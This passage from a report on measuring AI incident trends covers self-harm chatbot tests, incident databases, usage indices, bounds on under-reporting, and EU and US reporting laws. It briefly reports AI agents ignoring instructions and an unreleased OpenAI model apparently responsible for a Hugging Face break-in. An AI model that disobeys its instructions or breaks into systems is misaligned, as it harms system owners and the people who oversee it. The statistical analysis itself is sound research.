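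A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. But clinicians who graded answers to difficult self-harm conversations for OpenAI found that the October version gave only 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's automated test results for the October update also conflict. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that failures in conversations about self-harm intent fell from 12.6% with the August version to 6.7% with the October version. Two weeks later, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a failure rate of 10.7% for both versions.

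Rerunning the calculation with one assumption changed at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Harm per conversation, 2025 relative to 2024 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 59% | 31% |
| The October update made no difference | 0.63 | 47% | 42% |
| Other chatbots didn't improve | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Bad answers fell by 52% in August, then stayed level | 0.71 | 33% | 55% |
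| Bad answers fell by 52% in October, with no earlier improvement | 0.81 | 18% | 72% |

The third row assumes that ChatGPT had about 65% of users in the last five months of 2025. Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the decline is fairly robust if OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations at all. But in three of the four alternatives, most of the weight moves to the unclassifiable category. Medium confidence therefore seems a little high for a result that depends on one company's tests of its own product.

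The average could also hide a worse trend for some users. Most of the widely reported suicides that families have linked to chatbots involved teenagers, many of whom use chatbots that play a character. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or character platforms separately. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026. A count of bad answers would miss the failure in that headline, because a chatbot could answer a teenager well and still not alert the parents.

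### The same question in the incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each relevant entry in the AI Incident Database described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. That is at least a 5,000-fold rise, compared with 1.7-fold in the estimate based on users.

Two of the twelve entries for 2025 account for nearly all of the total. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The harm OpenAI described began before the company published its figure. That figure also counts people who raised the subject, so it measures exposure rather than bad answers. The statement was probably the October 2025 announcement, in which case the database's total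 and the user-based estimate partly share a source.

The OECD monitor's 77 matching entries for 2025, by contrast, yielded only three individual cases. Three cases and a total that depends on two entries are weak support for Mengesha and colleagues' claim that the databases point in the same direction as their own estimate. In the simulation, the databases only set a minimum for harm. That minimum has almost no effect, because even 110,025 is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million bad answers.

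### Incidents and use across generative AI

Insurers would like a measure for all generative AI that works like road deaths per mile. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use. They set each data series to 1 in 2023, or in its first available year, and averaged the series within each index. They counted business spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

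Trout and colleagues describe problems with every series:

| Series | Main problems |
|---|---|
| **Incidents** | |
| AI Incident Database entries | Public attention adds entries, but familiar failures get less coverage |
| OpenAI's moderation and abuse reports | Better detection adds cases, and several users may report the same one |
| Anthropic's account bans and abuse reports | Better detection adds cases, there are no figures for bans in 2023, and some of the 2024 figures are projections |
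| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market, and an allegation may be false |
| **Use** | |
| ChatGPT users and Gemini users (two series) | They miss most business use and don't show how much each person uses AI |
| ChatGPT messages | There is no figure for 2023 |
| Text and other data processed by AI models | Reasoning models and AI in Google searches inflate it, while more efficient models lower it |
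| Business spending on AI models | It omits companies' own models and doesn't adjust for falling prices |

From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each series and each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and lawsuits, so it relied on company reports with very little data for 2023.

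This test shows that no single series produces the fall, but it can't remove a bias that several series share, such as a falling chance that an incident is recorded. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell to 9% of its 2023 level. But the handful of people who do most of the database's work could hardly have added 19 times as many entries in 2025 as in 2023, so the ratio would probably have fallen even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

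They argue that the company reports make their result conservative, because the reports include harm that the companies prevented. That is true only if prevented harm is a growing share of the reports or detection is improving. A constant share would cancel out, since each series starts at 1.

The closest like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's figures. Its moderation actions and abuse reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12%. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year. If OpenAI got better at detecting abuse, then abuse per message fell by more than 12%, but the figures don't show how much more. They also exclude OpenAI's bulk removal of links to shared conversations in 2024, which made up more than 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year.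 Including that removal would have made the ratio fall far more steeply.

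## What the cases share, and how to test a claimed trend

Counts rose in almost all of these cases, but for different reasons, and some rises were much easier to check than others.

| Case | What rose | What else changed | Best available check | What survived it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents in the news | AI Incident Database total for 2025, by 55% | Late entries, editors' effort, press interest | Comparing totals of the same age, reading the entries | More entries, but unknown growth in harm |
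| US violent crime, 1973–1992 | FBI rate | Victims reported more, police recorded more | Victim survey, homicides | No clear long-term rise |
| Sexual deepfakes in schools | Known victims, by over a third | Readers sent in missed cases | Surveys, but none with repeated questions | No measurable trend yet |
| Crime in England and Wales, 2015–2026 | Police-recorded crime, by 44% | Police recorded more of what people reported | Audits, victim survey | About 23% overall, while surveyed violence fell |
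| Waymo crashes, 2023–2024 | Crashes, almost threefold | Miles more than quadrupled | Published mileage | More crashes, probably fewer per mile |
| AI-related child-abuse reports, 2024–2025 | Reports, 22-fold | Amazon reported mistaken matches | Totals by company, a charity's own analysts | Probably a real but much smaller rise |
| AI agents ignoring instructions, 2025–2026 | Incidents on X, 4.9-fold | More discussion, probably more use | Volume of discussion | 2.9- to 3.9-fold, with use unknown |
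| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024–2025 | OECD entries, from 8 to 77 | Duplicates, follow-up stories, more users | Estimated conversations, OpenAI's tests | Bad answers up 1.7-fold, but rarer per conversation |

Modern slavery and AI-related fraud complaints are missing from the table because each has figures for only one year.

Compulsory reporting still misses incidents that companies don't know about. US companies must report child-abuse material they know about, but a company that never looks for it has nothing to report. Carmakers must report crashes involving driver assistance, but some rarely hear of them. For measuring trends, the main advantage of a legal duty is that its written rules change on known dates, so an analyst knows where to look for a break in the data. Voluntary reporting can change without announcement, as when an editor takes an interest in Kosovo or X users start attaching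 transcripts to their complaints.

Knowing the exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, matters more. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, so a large part of the uncertainty in its crash rate comes from chance, and that part shrinks with more driving. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the number of conversations about suicide from web traffic and a single percentage from OpenAI. More data of that kind would repeat the same errors.

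When one reporter dominates a count, it can distort the total, but the distortion is easy to find. Amazon alone distorted the American total of AI-related child-abuse reports, and a breakdown by company was enough to reveal it. With many reporters, individual differences tend to average out, but a breakdown by reporter won't reveal a change that affects all of them, such as growing press interest.

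### Seven steps

Someone testing a claimed trend can work through these steps in order:

1. Fix the question, the definition and the date basis before looking at the figures. The question may concern total harm or harm per use, and the dates may be those of the events or of the entries. Choosing afterwards leaves too much freedom. Waymo's cars had a crash rate 83% above or 88% below that of human drivers, depending on which crashes the analyst included.
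2. Complete the recent periods by estimating late entries, or compare totals of the same age.
3. List every change in rules, staff, sources and detectors, with its date. Where possible, code a sample under the old and new methods to get a bridging factor.
4. Hold the reporters constant. Recount using only those who reported in both periods and looked for harm in the same way, and show new reporters separately.
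5. Divide by exposure if the question is about harm per use. If exposure is a guess, try several values.
6. Look for an outside check that doesn't share the record's weaknesses, such as a survey, an audit or a kind of harm that rarely goes unnoticed.
7. State a range for the growth in events, along with the change in capture probability that would explain the whole rise.

Steps 3 and 4 can correct for the same thing twice. For example, an analyst who scales down the child-abuse total to allow for Amazon's scanning shouldn't also remove Amazon from the panel.

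Public data support only some of these steps for the AI Incident Database's rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The question is whether the total number of events that fit the database's definition grew. Both figures are probably first totals, counted about equally long after each year ended. Step 3 is harder because nobody has published how many hours the editors worked in each year. Step 4 would need each year's entries broken down by submitter. Step 5 doesn't apply to a question about total harm. For step 6, the closest available measure is the survey of business leaders, in which the share reporting an incident was 8% in both years, but it misses most scams and deepfakes. The remaining step is to give a range.

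### A range for unknown capture

Suppose the count grew by a factor g, and the capture probability grew by a factor of at least 1 and at most R. Then the number of events grew by a factor between

g / R and g

For the rise from 233 to 362, g is 1.55. The lower end depends on how much better the database could have become at catching incidents:

| Largest plausible growth in capture (R) | Example | Lowest growth in events |
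|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 10% | +55% |
| 1.2 | 10% to 12% | +29% |
| 1.55 | 10% to 15.5% | 0% |
| 1.8 | 10% to 18% | −14% |

If the database recorded 10% of incidents in 2024 and 15.5% in 2025, better coverage would explain the entire rise. The upper end is 55% in every row.

Chance widens the range. If incidents enter the database independently, the 95% interval for g is about 1.32 to 1.83. With R at 1.2, events could therefore have grown by 10% to 83%.

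The capture probability could also have fallen, for example because familiar failures get less news coverage. Setting the minimum factor for this change at 1 assumes that it didn't fall. If capture changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, events grew by between 29% and 94%, before allowing for chance.

The best way to put an upper bound on R is to measure the capture probability, because no record can include more than 100% of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Better reporting could raise that count by a factor of at most 1.10, so if the count rose by half, collisions must have risen by at least 36%. If a list includes only 10% of events, better reporting alone could in principle raise its count tenfold.

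### What criminologists do with the same problem

Criminologists have used ranges like this for burglary. Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, followed the economist Charles Manski, who argues for wide bounds that rest on a weak, credible assumption over a precise figure that rests on a strong, untestable one. They studied ten cities in North Carolina, where nobody had measured how many burglary victims called the police. For each year, they assumed that every city's share lay within the 95% interval of the national victim survey's estimate. Dividing the police counts by the two ends of that interval gives bounds on the true number of burglaries:

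| | Charlotte | Asheville |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded burglaries, 2010 | 7,305 | 457 |
| Recorded burglaries, 2011 | 6,352 | 555 |
| Change in recorded burglaries | −13% | +21% |
| Bounds on all burglaries, 2010 | 11,742–13,396 | 735–838 |
| Bounds on all burglaries, 2011 | 11,496–13,236 | 1,004–1,156 |
| Change the bounds allow | −14% to +13% | +20% to +57% |

Charlotte's recorded fall is not good evidence that burglaries fell, because the national share of burglaries reported to the police dropped from 58.8% to 52.0% in the same year. That drop alone could have produced almost all of the recorded fall. Asheville's recorded rise is still evidence of a real increase, since less reporting by victims would have lowered the count.

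A reviewer objected that the intervals were too narrow, because a city may differ a lot from the national average. Brame and colleagues replied that wider intervals would only strengthen their warning. That is true for Charlotte, but wider intervals would weaken the finding for Asheville. The share of burglaries reported there would have had to rise by 21%, for example from 52% to 63%, to explain the whole increase.

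Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime* (2024) applies Manski's approach to the victim survey for England and Wales, allowing for wrong answers. The dark figure is between 0% and 77% of crimes under the weakest assumptions and between 35% and 41% under the strongest. The paper describes a range of 31% to 51% as credible, which allows for errors in a quarter of answers but assumes that nobody wrongly claims to be a victim.

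These ranges put limits on R. If an analyst knows only that the dark figure stayed between 31% and 51%, capture was between 49% and 69% in both years and could have grown by a factor of at most 1.4. Under the weakest assumptions the limit is 4.4, and under the strongest it is 1.1. A survey of AI harms would probably need wider bounds, because some people wrongly think they are victims.

*Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates* (Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2023) offers a tool for sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the result changes. The analyst first calculates a result from the unadjusted police figures, then chooses plausible values for the share of crimes recorded and for how strongly that share is related to the subject of the study. For each combination of values, the software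 divides the police figures by the recorded shares and recalculates the result.

Their example tests whether London neighbourhoods where residents trust each other and step in to stop trouble have less criminal damage. The police figures suggested that they do, and the link held under most of the assumptions tried. It was often stronger than in the police figures, possibly because people in these neighbourhoods are also more willing to call the police.

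For a trend, the analyst would replace neighbourhood trust with time, so the result would depend on how quickly the recording share changes. By default, the tool tries changes of up to 10% in either direction for each unit, which here would be a year. For comparison, Pina-Sánchez and colleagues report that police in England and Wales recorded roughly 25% of criminal damage in 2011–12 and 45% in 2018–19, so the recording share grew by a factor of 1.8 in seven years, or about 9% a year. To explain the whole rise in the AI Incident Database, its recording share would have had to grow by 55% in one year. That would be fast for a police service with more than 100,000 officers, but a database that relies on a handful of people could change much faster.

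### Are such ranges too wide to guide policy?

A range from a 14% fall to a 55% rise may not be much help to a minister who asks whether AI harm is rising. But giving only the 55% figure would add no information, because it assumes that capture stayed constant. Some ranges do establish the direction of a trend, as in the Asheville case.

Many decisions also depend on whether growth passed some threshold, not on its exact size. Suppose a regulator would tighten a rule if harm had grown by more than a quarter. If the count rose 55%, the regulator needs to know only whether capture grew by less than 24%. People can investigate this much narrower question by asking how many hours the editors worked and how many articles they received.

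A range that includes both a rise and a fall in total harm may still show whether harm per use rose or fell. If use doubled while the count rose by 55%, harm per use fell by at least 22%, unless a smaller share of incidents was recorded than before.

A harder problem is that R can itself be a guess. A company that wants to dismiss a rise can pick a large R, while a campaigner can insist that R is 1. Stating the value of R that would explain the whole rise makes both choices easier to challenge. A range that includes zero growth is not evidence of zero growth. A regulator also doesn't always need a trend, because a few deaths from the same preventable fault are reason enough to act, whether or not there were more than last year.

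### What the new reporting laws will do to the counts

New laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report some AI incidents:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks | Serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | In practice, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
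| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | From 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to clarify them. Under the draft, if an AI system misreads a medical test and a doctor then makes a harmful decision, the provider must report it as an indirectly caused incident, according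 to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If the final guidance treats indirect causes differently, the number of reported incidents will change even if the amount of harm stays the same.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 73, as the amended *Article 113* shows. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must copy the reporting duty into the EU's machinery regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets August 2028 as the target.

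European counts will therefore probably jump at least twice within a year, and some machinery incidents may be reported under a different law. Analysts should keep a separate series for each group of systems and treat the first year of each series as a period when companies are still learning what to report.

Article 55 also has gaps. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. The duty to report begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

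OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about that break-in anyway. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required this report but may not cover similar incidents in future. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see the same case as evidence that the law needs better information-sharing requirements. If companies test more agents on unreleased models, reports under Article 55 could fall while misbehaviour rises.

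Little of this information will reach the public in detail. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to publish companies' reports in any of the four laws, though California's provides for an annual state summary of anonymised, combined figures. The AI Office has at least begun to review incidents. In November it gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of AI developments that included them, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

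Even unpublished reports can affect the public lists. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, and the press covered it. As more companies file reports, journalists will learn of incidents they would have missed, so the press-based lists may grow too.

The American totals may be too small to show a trend. If California received three reports one year and eight the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

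### Keeping the trend readable

Legislators and regulators could design incident reporting systems so that their counts are comparable over time. One way is to keep a small core of events whose definition never changes, such as deaths and injuries that need hospital treatment. AI changes quickly and a fixed definition will miss new harms, but regulators can add categories for those as long as they publish the core count separately. The added categories make the reporting form longer, and the core may come to represent a shrinking share of the harm.

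When a definition has to change, companies could report under both versions for a few months. They will object to the extra work, but regulators can do much of that work using a sample of reports. If 300 of 400 sampled reports under a broader new rule would also have counted under the old one, the bridging factor, which converts old counts to the new definition, is 1.33, with a 95% interval of about 1.26 to 1.41.

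New reporting channels can also raise the count without any change in harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recommends having several channels, because different people know about different incidents. In the aircraft example, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports, so adding them as a new source would have raised the count by about 7.5% with no change in collisions. Labelling every report with its source takes little effort and lets analysts remove this effect. California's public hotline will need such labels.

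Audits could measure what companies leave out. A regulator could check a random sample of user complaints or agent logs, as inspectors do with police records in England and Wales. Repeating the audit every year would replace a guess about R with an estimate. But the auditors might have to read private conversations, and companies might keep fewer logs if logs could incriminate them. Requiring companies to keep logs for longer would solve that problem, but it would also expose more private conversations to auditors.

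Companies will resist publishing how much their systems are used because that information is commercially sensitive. But an analyst needs only the growth in use to test a trend, so companies could publish an index that starts at 100. The index could track sessions, conversations or miles without revealing how many there were. It wouldn't allow the comparisons between companies that many customers want.

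Repeated surveys can help check reports of harms that many people experience and notice, such as impostor fraud. They are expensive because measuring rarer harms takes tens of thousands of respondents, and they can't measure the catastrophic events that the two state laws are about.

The purpose of a reporting system also affects its counts. The European Commission wants Article 73 to give early warning of dangerous systems and to hold providers accountable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that few reporting systems manage both to support learning and to hold people accountable, because people report less when they fear being fined. NASA runs the main confidential reporting system in American aviation because it doesn't regulate airlines.

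Rewarding low counts would be even worse. Cranfield University's *How Measures Drive Behaviours* describes how targets gave British police a reason to record fewer crimes. Companies would have the same reason to report fewer incidents if regulators treated a falling count as proof of safety. A separate statistical body could publish the trend and run the audits, but it would need legal access to company records, and companies would trust it only if it withheld its findings from the regulators who could fine them.
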